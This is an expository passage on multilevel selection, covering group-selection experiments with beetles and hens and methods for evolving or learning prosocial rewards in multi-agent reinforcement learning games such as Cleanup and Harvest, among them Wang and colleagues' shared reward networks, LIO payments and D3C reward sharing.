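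Marín, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, searched 2,950 articles and found 280 that gave empirical support for selection at more than one level, 180 of them laboratory experiments and 100 studies of natural populations. This answers the claim that there is no evidence, but "support" means only that a study measured selection at different levels, and in some studies selection between individuals was stronger. Altruism is also only one of many traits covered. We therefore can't infer from the total how often group selection favours altruism, particularly since studies that found no group effect probably often went unpublished, as Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) acknowledges.

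Many biologists remain unconvinced. *Multilevel selection in the margins* (2025) found that all the textbooks it examined mentioned multilevel selection, but they generally dismissed it as unimportant next to individual selection and gave more space to kin selection, the explanation based on Hamilton's rule.

Kin selection and group selection may not be competing explanations. In the example with two groups, the Price equation and Hamilton's rule give the same rise in altruism. The Price equation adds up gains and losses by group, while Hamilton's rule compares what the average altruist and the average selfish individual receive. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* calls kin selection and modern group selection equivalent. When Traulsen and Nowak questioned whether kin selection was a suitable interpretation of their model, other biologists objected that the two approaches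 are equivalent.

Marín and colleagues deny that the two are mathematically equivalent. One difficulty is that b and c are fixed in the example but often vary in nature, where the value of one individual's help can depend on how many others are helping. We can still make Hamilton's rule fit by estimating b and c separately for each population. The rule then describes any change correctly but is less useful for predicting one.

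The between-group term in the Price equation can be positive even when an individual's group has no effect on its fitness. Suppose Group 1 has eight fast deer and Group 2 has two, and speed adds 2 to a deer's fitness whatever its companions are like. The between-group term is 0.18, but Williams would rightly object to calling this group selection. Contextual analysis, a statistical method that Marín and colleagues describe, avoids the mistake by estimating the effects of an individual's own trait and its group's traits together. For the deer, the group effect is zero. In the altruism example, being an altruist lowers an individual's fitness by 1, while living in a group made up entirely of altruists raises it by 5 compared with living in a group with none.

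Some of the disagreement is also about words. Krupp's *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (2024) opens with a critic's complaint that a new generation scatters the name "group selection" around "like confetti". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes several questions that people ask under the same heading, including which entity interacts with the environment, which shows adaptations and which benefits. Someone can accept that groups with more altruists leave more offspring and still doubt that groups have adaptations of their own.

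On both accounts, however, selection favours altruism only if altruists receive enough extra help from other altruists to make up for what they lose by helping, whether one attributes that extra help to relatedness or to variation between groups.

### Breeding beetles and hens as groups

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, controlled which populations of flour beetles reproduced. He founded each population with 16 adults, left it for 37 days and then counted the adults. In one treatment, the largest populations supplied the founders of the next round, and in another, the smallest did. In a control series, every population founded one successor, so selection could act only within populations.

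*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, beetle populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations had shrunk from over 200 to about 50. Selection between groups for large size therefore prevented most of the decline that selection within groups was causing, but it didn't make populations larger than they had been at the start.

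Wade tested the beetles' fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism to find out what had changed. Cannibalism was an important part of the answer. Flour beetle larvae eat eggs, and *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* cites later work by Wade and a colleague showing that population size evolved through inherited differences in cannibalism. A larva gets food by eating an egg but makes the population smaller, so selecting for large populations favoured restraint, while selecting for small ones favoured more cannibalism. Group selection favours whatever makes a group score well on the chosen measure, so it produces altruism only if altruism raises that score.

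Group selection also produced a surprisingly strong response. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that it worked even though Wade formed the groups at random, whereas individual selection on the same trait failed. The Utah slides suggest that the usual models underestimate group selection because they assume that the effects of genes add up. If a gene's effect depends on the other genes in the group, groups can differ more than one would expect from counting each gene.

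Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied group selection to hens, which peck and sometimes kill each other in shared cages. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that breeding from the best layers can make this worse because the most productive hens in a coop are often the ones that attack the others, so their daughters may lay fewer eggs in total. Muir housed each sire family (hens with the same father) in its own cage of nine and selected or rejected the family as a whole.

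| Measure (per year) | Early in the experiment | Generation 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. The extra eggs came mainly from hens living longer, since average survival doubled while the laying rate rose by about a third. By the sixth generation, mortality among selected hens in shared cages was about the same as the 9.1% in an unselected line that Muir kept in single-bird cages, where no hen could attack another.

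An unselected line kept in shared cages would have separated the effect of selection from other changes over the years better than this comparison does. The hens in each cage were also half-sisters or full sisters, so the experiment fits kin selection just as well. A hen that spares her sisters protects birds likely to carry the same genes.

Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series that argues for group selection, presents this as an answer to the critics. The experiments do show that group selection can work, but they remove most of the obstacles the critics had in mind. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists the conditions that most favour group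 selection: little migration, small groups, close relatives and no survivors from failed groups. A breeder can impose all of these and replace every group on schedule, so that groups turn over as fast as individuals do.

We also cannot tell from the experiments what changed inside the animals. A hen might stop pecking because she is less aggressive, less easily frightened or less interested in feathers. Any of these changes would keep her cage mates alive, and Muir's selection would have favoured them all equally.

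## Evolving the reward by the success of the group

Muir couldn't tell what had changed inside his hens, because selection acted on everything they inherited at once. Wang and colleagues applied selection between groups to learning agents, but only to an inherited formula that computes the agents' intrinsic reward. The formula has just 14 adjustable numbers, which researchers can inspect afterwards.

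### Fitness and reward

The approach builds on the idea that evolution determines what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns during its life how to get it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalised this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* A fitness function scores an agent's whole life in an environment, while a reward function supplies the rewards it learns from during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might face, and it doesn't have to resemble the fitness function.

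Their first experiment shows how far apart the two can be. An agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

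| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses more reward when it is also thirsty, although thirst itself doesn't affect fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, and 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer but led to lower fitness.

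Agents might come to value other agents' apples in the same way, because being rewarded for those apples makes cleaning easier to learn. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* makes a similar point about a hand-designed reward for reputation in Cleanup. By the end of training, this reward was very small compared with the reward from apples. The paper therefore interprets it more as a nudge that helps the population discover cleaning than as a taste for altruism.

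Economists call this two-step process "indirect evolution". Selection acts on preferences, which guide choices. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* argues that this differs from evolving behaviour directly, because preferences still guide an individual in a completely new situation.

### Population-based training

Wang and colleagues ran learning and evolution together using population-based training, a method that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Its original purpose was to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes with each update. Many networks train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, the algorithm compares their performance and replaces a weak network's weights and settings with those of a stronger one. It then changes the copied settings slightly, and training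 continues.

The copy includes everything the stronger network has learned, so inheritance is Lamarckian, unlike in animals. The score used to choose which networks to copy can differ from the reward they learn from.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used this difference in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flags. Winning or losing a five-minute match was too rare a signal to learn from. Each agent was therefore also rewarded for events in the game, such as capturing a flag, and had its own weight for each event. Population-based training adjusted these weights according to how often the agent's team won. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

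That experiment already evolved rewards according to a group's success. But teammates in Capture the Flag always win or lose together, so an agent can't improve its fitness at their expense, as it can in Cleanup and Harvest.

### A reward network with two hidden units

Wang and colleagues computed the intrinsic reward with a very small neural network. Its input f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent that receives the reward always first. The output is

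intrinsic reward = v₁ × max(0, w₁ · f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂ · f + b₂)

Each of the two terms comes from its own hidden unit. The unit multiplies the five inputs by its five weights w, adds the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output weight v then determines whether the unit raises or lowers the reward. Each unit has five weights, one constant and one output weight, so 14 numbers evolve in total.

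In the backward-looking version, the inputs are the players' smoothed rewards. Suppose that the second unit is switched off and the first adds up the smoothed rewards of the other four players. With v₁ = 0.02, the agents in the Cleanup example receive:

| Agent | From apples, per step | Others' smoothed rewards, added up | Intrinsic reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
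| B, C, D | 0.1 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| E | 0 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

This is almost the same as sharing rewards with a weight of 0.8, because an agent's smoothed reward is about 40 times the rate at which it eats. With v₁ = −0.02, the same network would make the agents spiteful, so evolution could produce either kind of reward.

The network can't reproduce inequity aversion exactly. Hughes and colleagues' penalties change slope wherever an agent's smoothed reward equals that of one of its four co-players, but the network's two hidden units allow only two such changes.

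### One cycle of the algorithm

In the main version, there is a population of 50 policies and a separate population of reward networks. Five hundred games run at once, so each policy plays in about 50 of them at any time. A cycle goes as follows:

1. The program draws five policies and one reward network at random. All five players use this network for the whole game.
2. The players act for 1,000 steps. At each step, the program updates every player's smoothed reward.
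3. It runs the reward network once for each player, with that player's own number in first place, to get the five intrinsic rewards.
4. Each policy learns from its player's extrinsic and intrinsic rewards added together.
5. The program updates the fitness scores. A policy's score depends on its own player's extrinsic return, and the reward network's score depends on the extrinsic return of all five players together.
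6. Once a policy or reward network has passed a trial period, population-based training can replace it with a changed copy of a fitter one. Policies compete only with policies, and reward networks only with reward networks.

A fitness score is a slowly moving average:

new fitness = 0.999 × old fitness + 0.001 × return in the latest game

If A's policy has a fitness of 100 before the example game, A's return of 200 raises it to 100.1. If the reward network has a fitness of 400, the group's return of 500 raises it to 400.1. A single lucky game therefore barely changes either fitness, and a game loses half its weight after about 700 more games.

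The trial period, or burn-in, lasts 4 million agent steps, which is 4,000 games. By then the score's starting value has about 2% of its original weight. The mutation rate is 0.1. A mutation raises or lowers a number in the reward network by 0.1, or changes the learning rate by 20%. It can also change by 20% the setting that encourages a policy to keep trying varied actions.

Wang and colleagues examined the evolved networks after 150 million training steps. That allows fewer than 40 rounds of selection if a network has to complete a new trial period after each change and both step counts mean the same thing. Each number would then have mutated about four times, so much of the selection may have been among the networks present at the start.

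### Which arrangements produced cooperation

The researchers compared this version with others in which each agent had its own reward network or had no reward network. Each agent's network evolved together with its policy, selected based on that agent's individual return. The researchers also compared grouping players at random with grouping them by similar cooperativeness rank.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
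| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | random | about 0 | about 400 |
| none | by cooperativeness | same as above | same as above |
| one per agent | random | no better | moderately better |
| one per agent | by cooperativeness | very high | very high |
| one shared by all five players | random | very high | very high |

(The entries give the group's total return with backward-looking networks.)

In Harvest, a group scores the baseline of 400 if everyone collects apples as fast as possible and the apples run out. The last two arrangements did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, and no designer had to choose the form of the penalties. The comparison is approximate because Hughes and colleagues used a different learning algorithm.

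Matching agents by cooperativeness is a version of the greenbeard idea in which agents can't easily fake the signal, because the program calculates it. In Cleanup, agents ranked higher the more steps they spent cleaning in their last game. In Harvest, they ranked higher the further their return fell below the group's average. The Harvest measure is crude, because an agent that can't find apples or that others have fined also counts as cooperative.

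Matching cooperators with each other didn't help on its own. An agent rewarded only for apples learns to eat rather than clean, even when its partners clean, so the matched cooperators don't stay cooperative. A reward network changes this because the agent's learning can't alter it. Only population-based training does, by copying or mutating it.

Networks alone achieved little either. If E's network rewards it for the others' apples, E cleans and gets a low extrinsic return, so its network is less likely to be selected than A's. Wang and colleagues say that individual networks tend to evolve selfishly under random matching.

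In Harvest, agents with individual networks also fined each other more often than agents with a shared backward-looking network. Each fine lowers the group's return by 51 points, which accounts for part of the difference in returns. The agents with the shared network collected apples much more sustainably than the baseline agents, and their individual earnings were very similar. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable, even when the group's return was high. The researchers note that equal earnings aren't necessarily optimal there. A group can do well with some members cleaning while others eat.

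The error bands in the published graphs show how much results varied among the agents of a population, not how much they would vary if the whole evolutionary process were repeated. Agents in one population train with each other and copy each other, so similar results among them are weak evidence of how often evolution would succeed. No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

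### Past rewards or expected rewards

In a second version, the reward network received each player's expected future reward instead of its recent reward. Each agent already computes this forecast, called a value estimate, as part of its learning algorithm. Expected reward should in principle work better, because cleaning the river raises everyone's expected reward before anyone has eaten an extra apple.

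The forward-looking version with a shared network did better than the baseline but generally worse than the backward-looking one, and it was less stable. In Harvest, it also led to more fines and less equal earnings. According to the researchers, the forward-looking version did worse because its reward network is useless until the agents have learned to forecast well. The smoothed rewards used in the backward-looking version are accurate from the first game.

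The researchers also mention, without showing the data, that the forward-looking version did very well when learning signals could pass from one agent to another through the forecasts. The algorithm could then adjust one agent's forecasts to suit another agent's learning, which is a form of centralised training. They didn't pursue this approach because they wanted a process that could plausibly occur in nature.

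A prosocial reward can work well even when it depends on future rewards. Wei and colleagues' formula, which uses them, outperformed inequity aversion in pairs of agents. It takes the future rewards from the recorded remainder of each episode, so the agents' incentives don't depend on forecasts that may still be wrong.

### What evolved in each game

After training, Wang and colleagues inspected the backward-looking shared networks. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights was close to zero. They conclude that a simple reward was enough in this game, and that agents only had to find it rewarding when others received rewards. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. The researchers suggest that the reward in this game also had to discourage agents from letting others take too many apples.

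Two units with opposite signs could reward agents for each other's apples up to a point and penalize overharvesting. Suppose one unit adds 0.02 for each point of the group's combined smoothed reward, and the other stays at zero until the combined reward passes 20, then subtracts 0.05 for each further point. The intrinsic reward is then 0.4 when the combined reward is 20 but only 0.1 when it is 30. Units with opposite signs can also produce other reward curves, so the weights don't establish what the Harvest network rewarded.

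The weights on the inputs were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching. Any co-player could appear in any position of the list, so treating the positions differently had no advantage. This explains the weights on the other four players but not the weight on the agent's own number, which always comes first. If that weight was positive too, the networks also gave agents extra reward for their own recent apples.

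The difference between the games is the main evidence for evolving a reward instead of designing one, since Hughes and colleagues likewise found that guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. But this evidence again rests on few independent observations, because copying makes the networks in a population close relatives. Fifty networks with similar weights might all descend from one ancestor that succeeded by chance.

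### What the Price equation says about sharing

The Price equation shows why two such different arrangements succeeded. Call a reward network generous if it leads an agent to give up c so that the group gains b, which all five players share equally. If generous networks make up a share p of the population, both terms of the equation are proportional to p(1 − p). Without that common factor, they are:

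| Arrangement | Between groups | Within groups | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network per agent, random matching | (b − c)/5 | −4c/5 | b/5 − c |
| One network per agent, perfect matching | b − c | 0 | b − c |
| One network shared by all five | b − c | 0 | b − c |

With random matching, groups differ only by chance, and most of the variation lies within them. Generous networks then spread only if the benefit is more than five times the cost. When all five players share a network, no group contains both generous and selfish networks, so generous networks spread whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

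For b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.5, the sum including the common factor is −0.1 with individual networks under random matching and 0.5 with a shared network. Selection would therefore remove a generous act in the first case and spread the same act in the second. In the actual games, b and c change with the number of other cooperators, so these figures only illustrate the direction of selection.

Unlike in the individual condition, all five players in the shared-network condition carry the same network, and the researchers measured its fitness by group return instead of individual return. The second change makes no difference once the network is shared, because the players' average return is a fifth of the group's total, so both measures rank the networks in the same order.

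Wang and colleagues didn't report a condition that would separate the two changes, in which each agent keeps its own reward network but the network is selected on the group's return, as in Capture the Flag. All networks in a game would then get the same score, so the within-group term would again be zero. The between-group term would be (b − c)/5, which still favours generosity but more weakly, because each network's effect would be mixed with those of four others. If this worked in Cleanup, sharing would not be the only way to evolve a prosocial reward.

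### Competition that remains

The policies still compete within groups. In the Cleanup example, A's policy is credited with 200 and E's with 0, so population-based training will tend to replace E's policy with a copy of A's, which should work against cleaning.

Continued learning probably prevents the collapse. A copy of A's policy keeps learning from a reward that includes the others' apples. If too many agents stop cleaning, everyone's apples become scarce, and cleaning increases the copy's total reward again. An agent that cleans in some games and eats in others can also keep a reasonable average. The experiments don't test either explanation. Selecting the policies on group return as well would show how much this competition lowers the group's return.

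It is also unclear how a good reward network outcompetes the others. Policies switch networks from game to game, so a policy that learns to clean under a generous network also tends to clean in games with selfish ones. Good training then benefits the whole population of reward networks, much as clean water benefits all five players. A network gains an advantage over the others mainly if the players behave differently in its own games.

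They can do so because each policy also receives its latest intrinsic reward as an input. A policy can therefore learn to clean when the network gives one signal and to eat when it gives another. The researchers describe the shared network as closer to evolving a form of communication than to supplying more frequent rewards. One could test how much cooperation depends on observing the signal by training the policies on the intrinsic reward without including it in their inputs. If cooperation disappeared, the network would be working partly as a convention for coordinating behaviour, regardless of what it rewards.

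### Group selection or selection among clones

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model isn't a standard case of multilevel selection. In the standard case, each lower-level unit belongs to a particular higher-level unit, as an altruist belongs to a group. In their model, the policies are the lower-level units and the reward networks are the higher-level ones, but the policies constantly move between networks.

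The researchers compare this with plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from their surroundings or from each other. They also suggest seeing a reward network as a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that follow it do well, even if some of their members do badly.

Five players with the same network are clones with respect to the reward, so their relatedness is 1 and Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c, the same condition as in the Price equation. The researchers list kin selection among the mechanisms they would like to study next, but their shared network is already its most extreme form. Intermediate relatedness remains an open question, although Rosseau and colleagues cover that range with rewards they wrote themselves.

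Experiments with robots compare related and unrelated groups directly, although they evolve the robots' behaviour rather than a reward. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn 1 point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned 1 point for every member of the group.

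*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related robots evolved to push large ones at the expense of their own fitness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) report in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* that altruism in simulated groups of foraging robots depended on relatedness and on the costs and benefits of helping.

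*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* comes closest to Wang and colleagues' comparison. Each of 100 simulated robots worked either with a random partner or with a clone of itself. In ten runs of 500 generations, robots with random partners became efficient foragers but hardly ever helped, and they helped even less than they would have by chance if they couldn't see their partner. Robots with clones evolved to help often. Random partners correspond to individual reward networks and clones to a shared one, so this earlier work would lead one to expect the result under the shared network. Wang and colleagues' work is new in that selection acted on a reward, and the agents still had to learn a difficult game from it.

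### Social rewards that evolve without group selection

Some prosocial rewards can evolve through individual success alone. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, using repeated games in which two players adjust their strategies. A selfish learner adopts a new strategy only if its own payoff rises. The alternative learner tries to raise the players' combined payoff when both earn about the same, and to bring their payoffs closer together when they differ widely.

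In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of them was replaced by the other kind of learner, most runs ended in cooperation. This learner starts to cooperate in response to its partner's actions, until cooperating becomes the partner's best choice too. Both players then earn more than two defectors would.

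The researchers next let learning rules spread according to their long-run payoff. Selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games, even without competition between groups, provided that learning rules changed much more slowly than strategies. Selfish learning won when both changed at a similar pace.

Wang and colleagues' individual networks also changed slowly, yet the agents stayed selfish under random matching. A likely reason for the difference is that McAvoy and colleagues' players kept the same partner while they learned, so a player that taught its partner to cooperate collected the benefit itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, partners changed with every game, so most of that benefit went to strangers. Letting the same five agents play together for a long time would test this explanation.

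Another kind of social reward evolved in a simulation described in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025). Agents gain energy by eating, reproduce when they have enough, and die when they run out. They have no fitness score. Offspring inherit four reward weights, with mutations. The weights are for eating, moving, being close to prey, and being close to predators. Unlike Wang and colleagues' agents, the offspring don't inherit anything their parents learned.

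In most runs under the standard conditions, prey evolved a positive reward for being near other prey. In one run, two lineages with different rewards coexisted. One formed larger groups, while the other kept apart, turned away from predators more strongly, and eventually outnumbered the first. When food was scarcer, more prey evolved a negative reward for being near other prey. When stationary hazards replaced predators, the reward weight on other agents was negative in every reported run.

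This reward is social but not altruistic, because it depends on where the other agents are rather than on how well they do, and an agent that seeks company may itself be safer for it. The changes in the reward's sign also show that such a reward can depend closely on the conditions under which it evolved.

More surprisingly, predators with the largest mouths, which made hunting easiest, evolved a negative reward for eating in most runs. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this may help them avoid wiping out their prey. Wynne-Edwards proposed this kind of restraint, but the usual objection is that a greedier predator should leave more offspring. The researchers also left out one of six runs with large mouths, in which greedy predators died out after a sudden fall in the number of prey. Excluding extinct populations is itself a form of selection between populations, so the remaining predators may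 also look more restrained than evolution usually makes them.

### Selecting for more than the total

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also optimises group welfare, but without evolving a reward. A language model writes policies for social dilemmas, including a ten-player version of Cleanup, and an outer search tries to improve the process that produces them. According to the paper, this turns the dilemma into a problem of coordination and scheduling, because players' individual interests no longer constrain the solution. Wang and colleagues' method removes the conflict between individual and group interests only from the selection of reward networks, so the policies still face it.

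The 2026 paper also uses a second target, the return of the worst-off agent. In Cleanup, the example group's total return is 500, the same as that of a group in which all five agents take turns cleaning the river and earn 100 each. But the worst-off agent's return is 0 in the example group, because E gets nothing, and 100 in the group that takes turns. A reward network evolved to maximize the group's total can therefore succeed while one agent does all the cleaning and gets no apples.

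All of Wang and colleagues' reward networks also had exact information about every player's rewards or forecasts. The researchers propose adding noise to this information, or replacing it with something an agent could observe nearby, such as the equivalent of a smile or a frown. They also suggest letting agents recognise each other from one game to the next and deceive each other. Deception would be an especially hard test for the shared network, because an agent that could appear poorer than it is might get the others to clean for it. Sharing the same reward network would not protect them, since selection among the policies would still favour the deceiver.

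## Learning the prosocial reward without evolution

Wang and colleagues used evolution to improve rewards by slow trial and error. Gradient methods instead calculate which small change to the rewards would help, then make it. They still use two loops, an inner one that trains the agents' policies on the current rewards and an outer one that adjusts the rewards. The designer's choice of what the outer loop should improve largely determines whether it produces a form of trade or rewards that count others' gains.

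### Paying for cooperation

Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that pays rewards to the other agents. It takes in the agent's view of the game and what the others have just done, and pays each of them an amount between 0 and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other as they go.
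2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more apples and payments.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment network to raise its own extrinsic return in the new episode, minus a charge for what it paid.

The last step works because the recipient's update is a formula in which the payments appear. The payer can therefore calculate

effect of a payment on own return = effect on recipient's new policy × effect of that policy on own return

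An ordinary learner with an extra action for giving rewards can't make this calculation. It learns from what happens within an episode, but the rewards it gives change the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes. When Yang and colleagues tested such learners, some learned to give rewards usefully, but the results varied widely between runs.

A Prisoner's Dilemma shows what the payer learns. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 0. Cooperating costs a player 1 and is worth 2 to its partner, whatever the partner does. The recipient therefore becomes more likely to cooperate whenever

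payment for cooperating − payment for defecting > 1

The partner's cooperation is always worth 2 to the agent giving rewards, so the fourth step always raises the reward given for cooperating and lowers the reward given for defecting. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents end up cooperating with each other, and found the same result in simulations.

A paying agent paired with an ordinary learner bought its partner's cooperation and defected. The pair's combined return was about −3, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation. With payments included, the recipient did at least as well as it would have under mutual defection. But its extrinsic reward was the worst in the game, and the payer's objective did not penalize this.

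Payments were free in this game, but agents can also learn to make them when they are charged for it. In the researchers' Escape Room game, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another pulls a lever and loses 1 by doing so. Pairs of paying agents came close to the maximum combined return of 9, even though they were charged the full amount they paid. However, the payment network learned from this charge at a tenth of its usual rate. The agents that left through the door kept paying the ones that pulled the lever. The lever-pullers learned to pay almost nothing, because paying brought them no benefit.

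The Cleanup test used two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, with episodes of 50 steps and no fining beam. Over five runs, the agents that could reward each other collected significantly more apples than inequity-averse agents, and nearly as many as agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. One agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and gave the cleaner a reward of up to 2 per step, twice the value of an apple. Judged by extrinsic return alone, the cleaner looks as altruistic as agent E in the five-agent example, but unlike E, it receives rewards from the other agent for its work.

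In Cleanup, the payer was charged only 0.0001 of the wage, so it was charged 0.0002 for a payment of 2. Yang and colleagues found that a high charge could drive payments to zero before the agents had learned what payments achieve. If payers had to give up the full amount the cleaner receives, a larger group would face a new dilemma, because A, B, C and D would each benefit from E's cleaning but prefer the others to pay for it.

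There are also reasons to doubt that the Cleanup result is strong evidence for the method. In *D3C* (2022), Gemp, McKee and colleagues trained ordinary selfish agents in the same small version of Cleanup, and those agents solved it too. Yang and colleagues' own selfish agents had learned to clean but then competed for the apples. The two teams used different implementations, and the choice of learning algorithm can matter a lot. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), agents trained with PPO in a commons game kept overharvesting however long they trained, while agents that learned from stored past experience behaved quite differently in the long run. Doing better than inequity-averse agents is also a weak test here, because Wei and colleagues found that inequity aversion did little for pairs.

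The method needs a lot of information. In its basic form, each agent that gives rewards has access to the other agents' policies and learning updates. A decentralised version estimates the policies from behaviour, but still needs to know what the other agents see and what rewards they receive. This version solved Escape Room more slowly than the basic one.

Agents free to abandon the arrangement would often have reason to keep it, because a cleaner that quit would lose its payments and a payer that stopped paying would eventually lose the cleaning. Yang and colleagues' recipients can't refuse payments, but they have little reason to. The arrangement lasts only while both sides gain, however, so the maximum payment has to exceed what the recipient gives up. A designer may have to change that maximum when the game's payoffs change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026)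 addresses this situation.

### Dividing a fixed total of reward

Gemp and colleagues' method, D3C, starts from the efficiency of the whole group. Game theorists measure inefficiency with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst stable outcome divided by the lowest possible total cost. In one of the paper's examples, four drivers each need 65 minutes to reach their destination. When a new road offers a shortcut, each driver gains by taking it, but the resulting congestion makes every trip take 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 80/65, or about 1.23.

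To lower it, each agent divides its own reward among all the members of the group, itself included. The shares add up to 1, so the agents can redistribute reward but can't create it. At the start, each agent keeps 99%. Suppose A, B, C and D in the Cleanup example each eventually give E 20% of what they earn from apples. A then receives 0.16 per step, B, C and D receive 0.08 each, and E receives 0.10, which keeps the total at 0.5.

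E's share depends on how much the others eat, unlike a wage, which depends on what the recipient does. E's reward therefore rises when they gain, as it would under ordinary reward sharing. But here the others decide how much E's reward depends on them, and they give up what E receives.

Each agent keeps its current shares while its return is improving and changes them when its return is getting worse. In simple games, the agents can calculate the best direction for the change. In Cleanup, they estimate it by altering the shares slightly, training for a short random period and checking whether their return has fallen. Gemp and colleagues call this an evolutionary strategy, but it involves no population and no selection between agents.

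Gemp and colleagues start from an upper bound on the group's price of anarchy and split it into one part for each agent. Each part depends on the agent's return after sharing, which includes what the others have passed to it. They also tried a version that used only each agent's original return. In a prisoner's dilemma, this version worked for two players but failed for three, five and ten.

Another variant, closer to what we would ordinarily call altruism, let agents choose whose losses to take on, but it made no significant progress in the same game. In the version that worked, agents passed their own losses to others. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing, because the others can't refuse, though the victim also learns about the harm it causes. These comparisons cover only one game, and the paper gives no figures for either failed variant.

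Over ten training runs in five-player Cleanup, D3C agents earned higher group and individual returns than selfish agents. D3C also divided the work more evenly than training directly on the group's total return, which always led to two agents cleaning while the other three ate. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. In HarvestPatch, D3C also improved on selfish learning, but slowly.

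Each agent only has to broadcast its reward and doesn't need access to the others' policies, so this method requires far less information than the payment method. Depending on the game, an agent may do better if it stops sharing. In Cleanup, A could keep all its apples and rely on the shares from B, C and D to keep E cleaning, so the agents could face the original dilemma again when deciding whether to share.

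Gemp and colleagues prove that D3C agents have lower costs than selfish agents in their prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses separately how to treat every other player. With ten players, five of them selfish, each D3C agent has a cost of 8.2 and each selfish agent a cost above 9. The D3C agents can cooperate with each other while defecting against the selfish ones. They can't do this in Cleanup, because clean water makes apples grow for everyone.

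### Inferring a reward from resilient groups

A designer can record how groups behave, rank the recordings and infer a reward that would favour the better ones, instead of starting from a formula for sharing. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did this in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* for two agents harvesting a tree with 16 apples on an 8-by-8 grid.

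They ranked the recordings by resilience, or how well the group holds up and recovers when something disrupts the game. For each recording, they compared a disrupted game with an undisturbed one on four indicators: how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how unequally the agents eat, and how long they go between meals. Higher values are worse for the last two, so the researchers presumably reversed them before scoring. They combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, so a group can't make up for starving one member by eating well overall. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of only 0.3.

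The researchers then fitted a reward function so that better-ranked recordings would earn more in total. One of their two methods treats the ranking as uncertain:

probability that X ranks above Y = exp(reward of X) / (exp(reward of X) + exp(reward of Y))

If the function gives X a total of 3 and Y a total of 2, this probability is about 0.73. The method adjusts the function to make the actual rankings as likely as possible. The other method requires the better recording's total to be higher by a set margin.

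Finally, they trained new agents on the game's own reward, on the inferred reward or on a combination of the two. Groups trained on the combination lasted longer, collapsed less often from depleting the apples and maintained their performance under disruption. Since the inferred reward depends on the state of the whole game, it can reward an agent for leaving apples on the tree. The combination also gives each agent a reason to eat.

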